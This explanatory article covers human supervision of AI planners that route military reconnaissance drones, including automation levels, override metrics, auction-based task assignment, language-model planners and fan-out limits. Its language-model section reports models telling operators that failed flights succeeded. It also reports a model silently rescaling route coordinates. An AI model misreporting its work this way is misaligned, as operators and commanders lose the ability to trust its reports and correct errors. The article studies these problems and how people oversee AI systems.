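# Human oversight of AI that routes military reconnaissance drones

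## What does an AI that routes reconnaissance drones do, and who watches over it?

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military work of collecting information about an area or a target and turning it into reports that commanders can use. Unmanned aircraft now do much of this work. Armed forces are giving software part of the job of deciding where each aircraft flies, in what order it visits its targets and where it points its cameras. This software, called a planner, assigns drones to tasks and computes or recommends their flight paths. The operator is the person who supervises the planner and the drones, whether or not that person can fly the drones by hand.

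The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes ISR, which yields data and information, from intelligence, which is what analysts make from them. A drone's route therefore comes early in a long chain of work, and most people in that chain never see the aircraft.

### From a request to a report

Suppose a brigade commander wants to know whether armoured vehicles are crossing a bridge at night. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) divides the work of finding out into five processes: task, collect, process, exploit and disseminate. They can run one after another or at the same time. American doctrine has a longer list, from planning and direction to evaluation and feedback, but the request would follow much the same path.

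Tasking begins with a group of staff who manage collection requirements. They check that each request comes from a valid source, that no earlier or planned flight already answers it, and that it sets tight limits on time and place. They would accept "Which vehicle types cross the bridge between midnight and four?" but return "Watch the river" to the sender. They then rank the requests by the commander's priorities and match each one to a sensor and an aircraft, working down the list until no aircraft are left. There are rarely enough aircraft, so some requests go unmet. A drone can cover more requests by "collecting in transit", which means recording several minor targets that it passes on the way to an important one. A second group, the collection operations staff, plans how to carry out the agreed tasks, including what happens if an aircraft is lost.

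Collection planning depends on the task, the target and the threat. A tank has a visible shape, gives off heat and emits radio signals. Moving-target radar can detect it while it drives, and imaging radar can record it when it is parked. Planners often combine sensors through cueing, in which one sensor directs another. For example, a radar aircraft might detect movement near a bridge and send a video drone to identify the source, under an arrangement the crews made before take-off.

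An urgent request can also pull an aircraft off its current job in flight, which the UK Ministry of Defence calls dynamic tasking. The requester, the aircraft's controllers and the collection staff usually settle the change over secure chat, and an authorised manager weighs the new task against the existing plan and records the decision. A fast planner is most useful for rerouting in flight, but that is also when people have the least time to check its work.

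Processing then converts the sensor data into a usable form, and exploitation establishes what the data show and what they mean. For example, an analyst who sees a tank moving south and knows that friendly troops are a kilometre further south can report an approaching threat, which the raw video alone would not reveal. Dissemination sends that finding to the brigade commander and anyone else who needs it.

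### What a route decides

A reconnaissance drone's route can have serious consequences even if the drone never fires a weapon, most plainly because the route affects what the sensors record. Distance affects how much detail a sensor can resolve, so if a drone passes too far from a bridge, its footage may show only that a vehicle is there, when a closer pass would have identified a tank. Timing matters as much. If a convoy crosses at three and the drone arrives at five, the video shows an empty bridge, and a hurried viewer may take that as evidence that nothing crossed. And while the drone is over the bridge, it can't also watch the next village.

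The route also determines who is watched. The UK Ministry of Defence says that most platforms collect more incidental data (whatever the sensors record beyond the assigned target) than requested data. It wants analysts to treat all of it as potentially valuable. A drone that crosses a town on its way to a bridge can therefore bring the townspeople into military data even though no request named them.

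Flying closer gives a better picture but raises the chance of losing the drone, so every route balances the two. Commanders set limits on risk, and where air defences are strong they prefer sensors that can work from beyond the defences' reach. Some flights also risk provoking the adversary or revealing what the collector is interested in. In British doctrine, support to targeting is one of the three main outputs of ISR, so a routing error can leave a gap in the evidence on which someone later decides to use force.

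### Where software now acts

Software has advanced furthest in detecting objects. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes computer-vision models that find and label objects in live drone video, while human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels. Such software was needed because the United States had more cameras recording during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan than trained analysts to watch them, and some footage was never reviewed.

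The next step is to let software steer the sensors. *GA-ASI Awarded Smart Sensor Contract* (2020), from General Atomics, which makes the large American MQ-9 Reaper drone, announced a $93.3 million project to have onboard AI control an aircraft's sensors and direct its flight. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2022) described the resulting software as able to control several sensors, draw inferences and report observations without processing on the ground. A follow-on contract of about $94.8 million, announced in General Atomics' *GA-ASI Awarded AI Smart Sensor Contract* (2024), extended the work to contested environments, with completion planned for March 2026. The maker and the customer describe what the system is for but give no measure of how well it works. If it works, an analyst may receive a finished observation instead of the video earlier crews received, and have less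 to check it against.

Assigning aircraft and proposing routes came later. In January 2023 the UK Ministry of Defence still listed this as a future application, expecting machines to "decompose ISR problems, suggest solutions and task appropriate capabilities". The United States is now paying for such software. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays a November announcement about the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a development programme that began with an industry challenge in January 2026. It is meant to let one person task, manage and understand a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles from different makers.

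### From a crew for each aircraft to one supervisor for several

The MQ-9 shows the arrangement that such software would replace. The aircraft mainly collects intelligence, although it can carry missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* (current as of January 2025) lists a basic crew of a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who works the cameras and guides any weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* adds a mission coordinator "when required". *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) lists an intelligence analyst as the third member of the usual crew. A separate team near the front handles take-off and landing, and the mission crew flies the rest of the mission by satellite from the United States.

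In this arrangement, several people attend to one flight path. The pilot chooses a turn, the sensor operator notices at once if it spoils the view, and the analyst can ask for another pass.

Each crew had normally controlled one aircraft, but in December 2023 a U.S. Air Force special operations crew controlled three MQ-9s through a single interface, Givens reports in *Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise*. The command says it wants one crew, or even one operator, to control several aircraft, which could be of different types. The demonstration did not show how well one crew can watch three aircraft through a long and difficult mission.

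One person cannot steer several aircraft by hand, so the job becomes supervisory control. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, splits that job into five roles: planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. For the bridge mission, the operator would enter the targets and the areas to avoid, start the planner, watch the aircraft follow their routes, correct a route that goes wrong, and set the mission up differently next time. The colleague who used to notice a bad turn may be gone or watching another aircraft, which leaves most of the checking to one person.

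### Ten levels of automation

How much that person can check depends on what the software may do alone. This is usually measured on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues used the scale to design a simulated ISR mission with several drones. The scale applies to routes as follows.

| Level | What the planner does | What remains for the operator |
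|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Plots the whole route |
| 2 | Lists all the possible routes | Chooses one |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Chooses one |
| 4 | Recommends a single route | Uses it or plots another |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the operator approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its recommendation unless the operator objects in time | Vetoes, or lets it run |
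| 7 | Changes the route, then always reports the change | Corrects it afterwards |
| 8 | Changes the route and reports only when asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Changes the route and reports only if its own rules call for it | May hear nothing |
| 10 | Makes and carries out every decision, ignoring the operator | Nothing |

Rebensky and colleagues compared manual control with advice, consent and veto, the three arrangements that matter most for routing. Suppose that an enemy radar appears on the drone's way to the bridge:

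- **Advice:** the planner draws a detour on the map, and the drone keeps to its old path until the operator enters a new one.
- **Consent:** the planner prepares the same detour and sends it to the drone once the operator presses "accept".
- **Veto:** the planner shows the detour beside a thirty-second countdown, and the drone turns when the count reaches zero unless the operator stops it.

Consent and veto differ in what happens when the operator is busy. If the operator is distracted, a drone under consent keeps flying towards the radar, while a drone under veto takes a new route that nobody has examined. Which is worse depends on which route is more dangerous, and the planner may be wrong about that. Human-factors researchers call the two arrangements "management by consent" and "management by exception". The boundaries are loose, and Chen and colleagues place management by consent at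 roughly levels 3 to 5 and management by exception at about level 6.

"In the loop" and "on the loop" are even looser terms. In common use, an operator is in the loop when the route cannot change without that person's decision, as at level 5, and on the loop when the planner proceeds while the person watches and can step in, as at level 6. Rebensky and colleagues use "in the loop" more broadly. They left out levels 8 and above because the machine would then act without a human in the loop, so they still count a person with a veto as in the loop. A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore means little without a specified level.

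One system can also operate at several levels at once. Chen and colleagues relate the scale to four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drone might label vehicles automatically, recommend a route for approval, and then fly the approved route on its own.

Another limit of the scale is that its ten levels describe how far the software may go before a person objects, but not whether the objection takes effect. In a flight simulator study by Agbeyibor and colleagues, the effect of a participant's input depended on the mode. The 27 participants, nearly all without flying experience, searched for ships from the cabin of a simulated self-flying aircraft. In the basic mode, a click on the map immediately replaced the software's next waypoint. In a "collaborative" mode, the click was only a request, and the software could display an alert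 and continue its own search pattern. A collision-avoidance mode accepted the participant's destination but routed the aircraft around the range of enemy weapons. In a fourth mode, the participant could ask for a better search pattern and then accept it, deny it or have it recomputed.

### Measuring what the operator does

An override is any human action that rejects, changes or replaces a route or task assignment the planner has proposed or begun. For example, an operator might drag a waypoint away from a village. The number of overrides shows how often people step in, but not whether they were right to do so.

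Suppose a planner proposes 100 routes, of which 80 are correct and 20 would miss the target or fly into danger. The usual measures are calculated from what the operator does with these routes.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of the planner's recommendations that are correct | 80 of the 100 routes are sound, so reliability is 80% |
| Hit rate | Share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts | The operator accepts 72 of the 80 sound routes: 90% |
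| Correct rejection rate | Share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects | The operator rejects 5 of the 20 bad routes: 25% |
| Misuse | Accepting wrong advice | 15 bad routes go ahead |
| Disuse | Rejecting correct advice | The operator turns down 8 sound routes |

This operator judges 77 routes correctly, while someone who accepted every route would have judged 80 correctly. The oversight can still be useful, since the five bad routes the operator caught might have led to the loss of five aircraft, while rejecting eight good routes might have caused delays of only a few minutes each. But a high hit rate is weak evidence of careful checking, because accepting every route produces a perfect hit rate. The correct rejection rate shows whether anyone is catching errors.

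Calculating either rate requires knowing which routes were wrong. In a simulator, the experimenter knows because they planted the errors. On a real mission, nobody sees what the drone would have found on a different route, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from simulators.

Researchers also measure the operator's situation awareness. Chen and colleagues and Agbeyibor and colleagues both use the psychologist Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator with all three sees that a drone has turned east, understands that it is avoiding a radar, and foresees that it will reach the bridge ten minutes late. Agbeyibor and colleagues tested the first two levels by asking participants, right after each scenario, about, for example, the number and position of enemy ships or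 the condition of their own aircraft.

Workload is the demand a task places on a person. It rises, for example, when three drones need new routes in the same minute. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks the task went. In the original version, respondents also compare the scales in pairs to show which mattered most, and the overall score is an average weighted by those choices. After the bridge mission, an operator might report high time pressure and almost no physical demand. The score reflects how the work felt, so an operator who has stopped checking the planner's routes may well report a comfortable workload.

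## How does a planner turn sensor data into a flight path?

A planner for reconnaissance drones has to estimate where targets may be, divide the work among the aircraft and find a path for each one. OPS-USERS, a research system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the company Aurora Flight Sciences, is a useful example because its developers published the rules behind each step. It predates today's language models and works by explicit rules and optimisation, so a person can trace where a route comes from. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012) describes a version in which one person supervises four simulated vehicles: a rotary-wing drone, two fixed-wing drones (one of them armed) and a boat. The vehicles search for moving targets and track those they find. Researchers have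 also used the same displays to control small real aircraft and ground vehicles, according to *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012).

### From sightings to a probability map

Other software usually processes the sensor data before a planner uses them. For example, *Architecture of an AI-Driven Optoelectronic ISR UAV System with Operator-Supervised Autonomy* (Adam, Popescu and Gonzalez, 2026) proposes a small drone that would merge images, laser ranging and motion data into one spatial picture. The OPS-USERS simulation begins after that stage. In it, a vehicle can detect a target within the patch of ground its sensor covers. The operator then labels the target as hostile, friendly or unknown and gives it a priority.

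For targets that no vehicle has found yet, the system keeps a probability map. It divides the area into cells and gives each cell a probability of containing at least one undiscovered target. After a vehicle observes a cell, the system lowers that probability:

p(t+1) = p(t) × (1 − f)

Here p(t) is the probability before the observation, and f is the fraction of the cell that the sensor has just covered. Suppose a wood has a probability of 0.30. The probability falls to 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 if a drone covers half of the wood, and to zero if it covers all of it.

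The probability that a target is in the wood does not stay at zero, because targets can move in from neighbouring cells. The chance that a target crosses into a particular neighbouring cell during one update is v × dt ÷ (n × e), where v is the target's expected speed, dt the time between updates, n the number of open neighbouring cells and e the length of the cell's edge. If the target is expected to travel at 10 metres per second, cells are 500 metres wide, four neighbours are open and the map updates once per second, the chance is 10 ÷ 2,000, or 0.5% per second for each neighbour. The wood's probability therefore rises again, and after a while the wood is worth another search. Someone has to estimate the target's speed before the mission. The formula also assumes that targets don't react to the drones, but a driver who hears an engine may pull in under the trees.

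*Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* describes software that follows the same cycle to find missing objects. It shows an object's possible locations as coloured cells on a map and plans a search. If the search fails, it recalculates the map to account for that result and the object's possible drift.

Once a vehicle has found a target, OPS-USERS stores the target's position and velocity with a margin of error. The margin grows while no vehicle is watching the target, and it grows faster if the target was moving quickly when last seen. The system uses this growth to schedule the next visit. As a simplified example, suppose the margin grows at the target's own speed and a drone can reliably find a lorry again within 600 metres of its last position. The drone would have to return within one minute if the lorry was travelling at 10 metres per second, or within five minutes at 2 metres per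 second. If the margin becomes too large, the system marks the target as lost and returns it to the probability map.

Scheduled revisits let one drone follow several targets, but each target goes unobserved between visits. The planner would give low priority to a lorry that was standing still when last seen, even if an analyst knew the driver had only stopped for fuel.

### Dividing the work by auction

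Each area to search and each target to track becomes a task. OPS-USERS assigns tasks through the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which works like an auction. Each vehicle's onboard computer calculates its bid for a task, which is the amount the task would add to the score of that vehicle's plan. The vehicles exchange bids, each task goes to the highest bidder, and the bidding repeats until no two vehicles hold the same task.

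Suppose checking the bridge would raise the value of drone 1's plan from 50 points to 80, and drone 2's from 60 to 70. Each drone bids the points it would gain, so drone 1 wins the bridge by 30 to 10. Drone 1 would now reach the next village late, so the village would add only 5 points to its plan. Drone 2 bids 12 for the village and wins it. The tasks a drone collects this way are its bundle, which gives it a schedule several tasks long.

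To divide the tasks, the vehicles need to exchange only their bids. In the version that Cummings and colleagues tested, the calculation took less than a second for four vehicles and ten tasks. If the link to the ground fails, the vehicles can still follow and repair their plans. As long as messages can travel between all the vehicles, the algorithm guarantees that no two will be assigned the same task, but it doesn't guarantee that the tasks are worth doing.

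The basic auction also handles tasks that depend on each other poorly. In the cueing arrangement described earlier, a video drone is useful at the bridge only after a radar aircraft has detected movement there. In a 2010 MIT thesis, *Decentralized planning for autonomous agents cooperating in complex missions*, Whitten extended the algorithm to treat these dependencies as constraints. In a simulated complex mission, the extended version's assignment scores were up to three times as high as the original's.

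### Choosing the path

If a vehicle must leave for its next task at once, its computer finds the fastest path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method from 1959. The algorithm treats the map as a network of points joined by legs with known travel times. It searches outwards from the vehicle's position, always continuing from the unexplored point that the vehicle can reach soonest, until it gets to the destination. The path avoids obstacles already on the map and the announced paths of other vehicles.

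If there is time to spare, the drone either loiters near its last task or searches on the way, depending on what the operator chose before the mission. To plan a search, the computer lists the possible paths up to four waypoints ahead. For each path, it adds up the probabilities in the cells the sensor would cover, leaving out cells that another drone is already set to observe. It then selects the path with the highest total. The planning cycle repeats every second, so a newer path can replace the current one before the drone finishes it.

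Suppose a drone has two possible routes. Route A fully covers two cells with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, and route B fully covers two cells with probabilities of 0.20 each. All other cells within four waypoints have a probability of zero. The planner picks B because its total is 0.40, compared with 0.35 for A. Now suppose route A also has a cell with a probability of 0.60 at its fifth waypoint.

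| Route | Total within four waypoints | Fifth waypoint | Total over five waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The planner still picks B because the most promising cell on the map lies one step beyond its horizon. Looking further ahead takes much more computation because the number of paths grows exponentially. With eight possible directions at every waypoint, there are 4,096 paths of four steps and almost 17 million of eight. In the experiment, the planner needed to look only four steps ahead, and it still produced a new path each second. A short horizon makes the path only slightly worse where probability is spread evenly, but it does more harm when the promising areas are far apart.

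An operator can notice the distant cell without comparing paths, because the map display shades uncertain areas grey and a large unsearched patch stands out. The operator may also have reason to expect vehicles there. The operator right-clicks on the patch, creates a search task and sets its priority and time window. The task enters the auction, and if a drone wins it, the drone flies to the patch even though its own local search would have taken it elsewhere.

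In experiments by Cummings and colleagues, this kind of guidance helped the vehicles find more targets, but only for some participants and under conditions described in a later section. The guidance may help partly because it makes up for limited computing. Whitten compared the system's local search with a global search that used more information and looked further ahead. The global search found more targets, both with and without a simulated operator, so better software can replace at least part of this guidance.

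### What the operator sees and approves

The operator of OPS-USERS approves a list of tasks, which the developers call the strategic plan. The vehicles then divide the tasks among themselves and plan their own routes, and they can swap tasks without the operator's approval. An operator who accepts "watch the bridge" and "search the wood" has not approved which drone does either task or what route it flies, even if that route crosses a town. On the ten-level scale, the task list is at level 5 because it needs the operator's consent. The flight paths are closer to level 7, where the system acts and then informs the operator, if a moving icon on the map counts as informing them.

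Under this arrangement, one person does not have to steer four vehicles. But someone who knows that the operator approved the plan may still know very little about the route.

New plans arrive through a button on the map display. The button turns green and flashes when the planner finds a plan with a predicted score at least 10% higher than the current one. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) reports that a later version used a 5% threshold. The planner calculates these scores with its own formula, so a plan can score 10% higher and still be worse for the commander if the formula leaves out something the commander cares about.

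Pressing the button opens the schedule comparison tool, which shows three plans as coloured shapes. The current plan is grey, the planner's proposal is green, and a working version the operator can change is blue. The upper part of each shape fills according to how much area the vehicles would search. Below it, three bars show the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the plan includes. The shape with the most colour represents the best plan by these measures, so an operator can compare the plans at a glance.

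The operator can also ask "what if" questions. If the proposal leaves out a search of the wood, for example, the operator can drag that task into a triangle in the middle of the screen, and the planner tries to build a schedule that includes it. If it succeeds, the blue shape changes to show the consequences. If there isn't enough time or fuel, or more important tasks take precedence, the task pops back out. The operator then accepts the working plan or the original proposal, or cancels and keeps the current plan.

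These queries let people test a change before any vehicle acts on it. The coloured shapes are less helpful for finding a bad route. They show how much area a plan would cover and how many tasks it would complete, but not whether a drone would arrive after the convoy had left or whether its sensor would be close enough to identify the convoy.

### Where a wrong route comes from

Like a short planning horizon, the scoring formula, or objective function, often causes problems. The original OPS-USERS formula gave higher scores to plans that included many tasks, weighted by priority, and moved vehicles quickly between tasks. Its designers fixed the weights in advance, so the formula could not adapt when a commander's needs changed during the mission.

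Clare and colleagues built a version in which operators could select what mattered most: area coverage, search and loiter tasks, tracking, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. A selected goal received a weight of 1.0, and the others received 0.05, except that destroying targets received zero unless the operator selected it. Small changes to such settings can reverse a recommendation. Suppose plan X covers 80% of the area and tracks 40% of the known targets, while plan Y covers 50% and tracks 90%. If the score is a simple weighted sum of these two goals, the results are:

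| Goal selected | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.82 | 0.50 + 0.045 = 0.545 |
| Target tracking | 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.44 | 0.025 + 0.90 = 0.925 |

Either plan can be right, depending on what the commander needs at that moment. But adjustable weights create a new way to make mistakes. When an operator gave priority to area coverage, the vehicles followed the planner's search pattern instead of the operator's own search tasks. An operator who had forgotten the setting could mark the grey patch on the map and expect a drone, but none would come.

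Planners built for military use solve the same problem with more goals. The American company Charles River Analytics developed SPARTEN, a planner for reconnaissance drones, with U.S. Army funding. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate sets of routes and repeatedly selects and varies the better ones. The software scores each set on coverage, airspace conflicts, delay in delivering data, sensor performance, weather and whether people on the ground would hear the aircraft. Operators choose which goals matter most. The company's undated description gives no test results, so it doesn't show how well operators make that choice.

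Errors can also enter before planning starts. The OPS-USERS experiments assumed that sensors never miss a target or report a false one, and the update formula relies on the same assumption. If a real camera misses three targets in every ten, a wood that started at 0.30 still has roughly a one-in-ten chance of hiding a vehicle after a full pass, but the map shows zero. The planner then sends its drones elsewhere, and the display shows the wood as searched. A false detection, such as a tractor reported as a tank, can draw one drone after another back to the same field.

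Distance makes such mistakes more likely. Adam and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that detecting an object takes one or two pixels across its smallest dimension, and recognising what it is takes six to eight.

A planner's model may leave out facts that matter. OPS-USERS could not represent uncertainty about the condition of its own vehicles, and the experiment by Cummings and colleagues assumed that nobody could destroy them. A planner with those assumptions would not route drones around a new air-defence battery unless someone added it as an obstacle. Researchers call such planners brittle because they handle the variables their designers chose but can fail badly when something else becomes important.

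A brittle planner and a sound one can look alike to an operator. One participant in the study by Clare and colleagues complained that the planner left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed idle. Another wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Participants had less than an hour of training and knew little about the planner's constraints. A drone that seemed idle might have been short of fuel, or the planner might have missed a better plan. Without knowing which, an operator can't tell whether an override would improve the plan or make it worse.

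### What language models change

OPS-USERS needs someone to break a mission down into tasks, priorities and weights. In many planners from 2025 and 2026, the operator describes the mission in ordinary language and a language model breaks it down. Some of these planners also use a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, to choose places on a map.

In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) tested a system that plans drone flights from a written request. The operator writes a sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire." A language model works out what to inspect, and a vision-language model marks up to 15 waypoints on an older aerial map. It puts one waypoint in the middle of a building and spreads several across a forest or lake. The system shows the waypoints to the operator before it dispatches the drones. During the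 flight, a small model on each drone checks a camera frame every 16 metres and reports those that seem to show the incident.

Ordinary code still computes the routes. It assigns waypoints one at a time, starting with the farthest from base, and gives each to the drone whose round trip would stay shortest. Each drone then flies to its nearest unvisited waypoint. The developers stopped using the language model for this after one model in a prototype rescaled the coordinates without warning, which shifted every route. A person reading the model's description of the mission could easily have missed the error, because the description could be right even when the flight paths were in the wrong place.

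The system found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions (95.7%), using three different foundation models. In five of the 11 failures, no drone flew over the incident because the vision-language model had placed no waypoint near it. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the onboard model failed to report it. The first kind of failure resembles the short-horizon problem in OPS-USERS, since the right place is never among the options compared. But OPS-USERS keeps a number for every cell, so an operator can see which areas remain uncertain. A list of waypoints shows only where the drones will go, so the operator has to work out which areas it leaves out.

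Five drones on selective routes needed about 363 seconds of flight on average, compared with 719 seconds to photograph the whole area. They returned a median of 37 reported frames per mission to check. In the wildfire missions, a median of 57% of the reported frames showed the fire. At that rate, about 16 of 37 frames would be false alarms.

These results come from a simulation without wind, obstacles or battery limits, and the developers tuned the detection thresholds on the same maps they used for testing. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether an operator would notice a missing waypoint.

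*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which ten drone operators, from novices to experts, directed three simulated drones with different jobs: mapping, searching for survivors and relaying communications. The language model, the older Qwen-14B, wrote a program for the whole mission. It gave the operator a short summary, its stated reasoning and the code, and nothing ran until the operator approved. The operator could also reject the plan with a comment such as "Avoid the northwest quadrant", and the model would write another.

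| Method | Missions completed successfully | Average mission time |
|---|---|---|
| Operators wrote the program by hand | 87% | 1,295 seconds |
| Language model without added domain knowledge or worked examples | 11% | 393 seconds |
| Full planner, first plan run without review | 62% | 387 seconds |
| Full planner with operator review | 94% | 463 seconds |

Operator review added 76 seconds on average and prevented most of the failures. Half of the unreviewed failures involved wind zones that appeared after the mission had started, while others came from badly placed relay drones or poor paths around obstacles. Review therefore helped partly because operators could act on weather alerts that were missing from the model's stored knowledge. The result is good evidence for giving operators a way to add new facts, but weaker evidence that they can find mistakes in a plan when they have the same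 information as the planner.

Newer language models are much better at carrying out simple missions. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, connected language models to two standard drone autopilots and judged the flights from recorded flight data. The models issued commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point", and the autopilot flew the drone. On one autopilot, eight of the eleven main models passed at least 90% of their routine simulated missions.

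That score left out how long the drone hovered in the first mission, which the models timed poorly. Told to hold position for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials and ended the hold before eight seconds in 53. When the score included hold time, only one model reached 90% on the same autopilot. They struggled because a language model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another call to the software. A reconnaissance drone that must watch a bridge from midnight to four needs ordinary code to keep the time. Longer flights were also difficult, and only three of nine long missions succeeded with a model supervising.

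The models' reports were unreliable too. Across the whole study, the models reported 62 of 124 failed flights to the operator as successes. Ramos Silva and Burke traced 28 of these false reports to their own software, which often returned the word "success" after accepting a command but before the drone had moved. The other 34 originated with the models. An operator who reads "survey complete" should check the flight record before telling a commander that nothing crossed the bridge.

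Developers have responded by limiting what the language model decides. In *PEACE* (2026), a separate service checks each plan against safety constraints before the drone receives it, and if a flight fails, the system can replan only a limited number of times. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It uses language models to translate what a person wants but leaves the consequential decisions to fixed rules and tested physics models. These safeguards don't remove the need to check the mission itself, because a route can satisfy every safety rule and still go to the wrong village.

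Researchers also have more material for testing these planners than they did a few years ago. *MultiUAV-Plat* (2026) offers 1,500 tasks written in ordinary language, with 9,396 hidden checks on the results, for missions in which each drone has only part of the information. Tests of the people who supervise these planners are less advanced. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 participants with a background in drones or robotics watched recorded missions and said which system they preferred. Their preferences do not show whether they would catch a bad plan.

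Ordinary language may also make correcting a route look easier than it is. *LLM-Driven Self-Refinement for Embodied Drone Task Planning* (2025) compared a model's revisions of its own plans with corrections made by people. Experts in AI and drones did slightly better than the model, partly because they could see when a path broke a spatial limit. People without technical training often asked for corrections that the drones could not physically carry out.

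## What work is left for the operator, and how many drones can one person supervise?

Operators who no longer steer the drones still have a full job. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) describes the work at Vigilant Spirit, a U.S. Air Force research control station where one person supervises several drones and also looks at the images they collect.

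Most of the operator's tasks arrive in bursts, because one event on the ground tends to set off several of them.

| Task | What sets it off | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and limits | A new request or a change in the situation | Mostly before take-off, then in bursts |
| Classifying detections | A sensor finds an object | In bursts, when drones reach busy areas |
| Answering messages | A commander, analyst or other crew wants something | In bursts, around the same events |
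| Approving plans | The planner offers a new route or assignment | In bursts, after a detection, a loss or a new order |
| Noticing failures | Often nothing, so the operator has to look | All the time |

Noticing failures is the easiest task to neglect. Messages flash and new plans require an answer, but a drone flying to the wrong village may give no signal. The more time the other four tasks take, the less the operator has to look for failures.

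Hughes and colleagues worked through a convoy escort scenario in which the operator's tasks pile up. The drones look ahead along the road, scout other roads, investigate traffic jams and check possible bottlenecks. Some events force the convoy onto a new road, and at times there are too few drones to meet all its needs. When the convoy changes roads, the operator has to choose new places to search, approve new routes and decide which task to drop, probably while the convoy commander is asking whether the next bridge is clear.

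The same project tried to move some of the checking to times when operators were less busy. Its tool let them write mission rules in English, such as a limit on where drones may fly. Software translated the rules into formal logic and checked the planned assignments and routes against them. Such a tool can catch violations faster than a person can, but only for rules that someone thought to write.

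### The fan-out formula

The number of drones that one person can manage is called fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, two computer scientists, proposed the measure in 2003. Its simplest formula is:

drones per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again. If a drone can run unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can, by this calculation, supervise 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5 drones. While the first drone runs on its own, the operator can spend 30 seconds on each of the other four and return to the first just as it needs attention again.

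That schedule works only if each drone asks for help at exactly the right moment and the operator responds at once. The engineer Missy Cummings, whose MIT group tested OPS-USERS, added the time that a drone spends waiting:

drones per operator = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the result falls to 120 ÷ 45 + 1, or about 3.7, which in practice means three drones. With 30 seconds, it is exactly three.

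A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs a few seconds to work out what this one has been doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In a simulation described in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by up to 67%. Lost situation awareness caused most of the delay. Even when the drones acted unless the operator objected, which should have shortened the queue, lost awareness reduced the predicted number by 36%. More automation therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the operator still has to notice when to step in.

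### What the formula leaves out

Fan-out is based on averages, so it doesn't account for times when several drones need attention at once. Suppose a new air-defence radar forces all five drones to change course at the same time. If the operator takes 30 seconds to reroute each one, the fifth drone gets its new route after two and a half minutes. At 50 metres per second, it will have flown 7.5 kilometres by then, possibly towards the radar.

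The formula also treats the drones as interchangeable and their tasks as separate. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report by a university alliance for the U.S. aviation regulator, distinguishes "loosely coupled" work, such as deliveries by up to 100 identical drones with separate destinations, from "tightly coupled" work, in which the drones depend on each other. Reconnaissance is often tightly coupled. When a radar drone cues a video drone, for example, a delay to the radar drone also wastes the video drone's time, and the operator has to think about both together.

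A longer neglect time may not help as much as the formula suggests. If a better planner lets each drone work alone for 240 seconds instead of 120, fan-out rises from five to nine. But the operator returns to each drone after four minutes away and may need longer to understand what has changed. If this doubles interaction time to 60 seconds, fan-out falls back to five.

For human oversight, the most serious gap in the formula is that it gives a higher number when operators check carelessly. An operator who examines each route for 30 seconds can manage five drones, while one who presses "accept" after five seconds can apparently manage 120 ÷ 5 + 1 = 25. The higher number is correct only if five seconds is enough to tell a good route from a bad one, which fan-out doesn't measure. Any quoted number of drones per operator ought to come with the rate of correct rejections.

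### The 70% threshold

Another way to estimate the limit is to measure utilisation, the share of mission time the operator spends on tasks. Several researchers have found that performance falls when utilisation passes about 70%. The figure came from earlier studies of queues in human supervision, including air traffic control, and entered drone research largely through an experiment on missiles.

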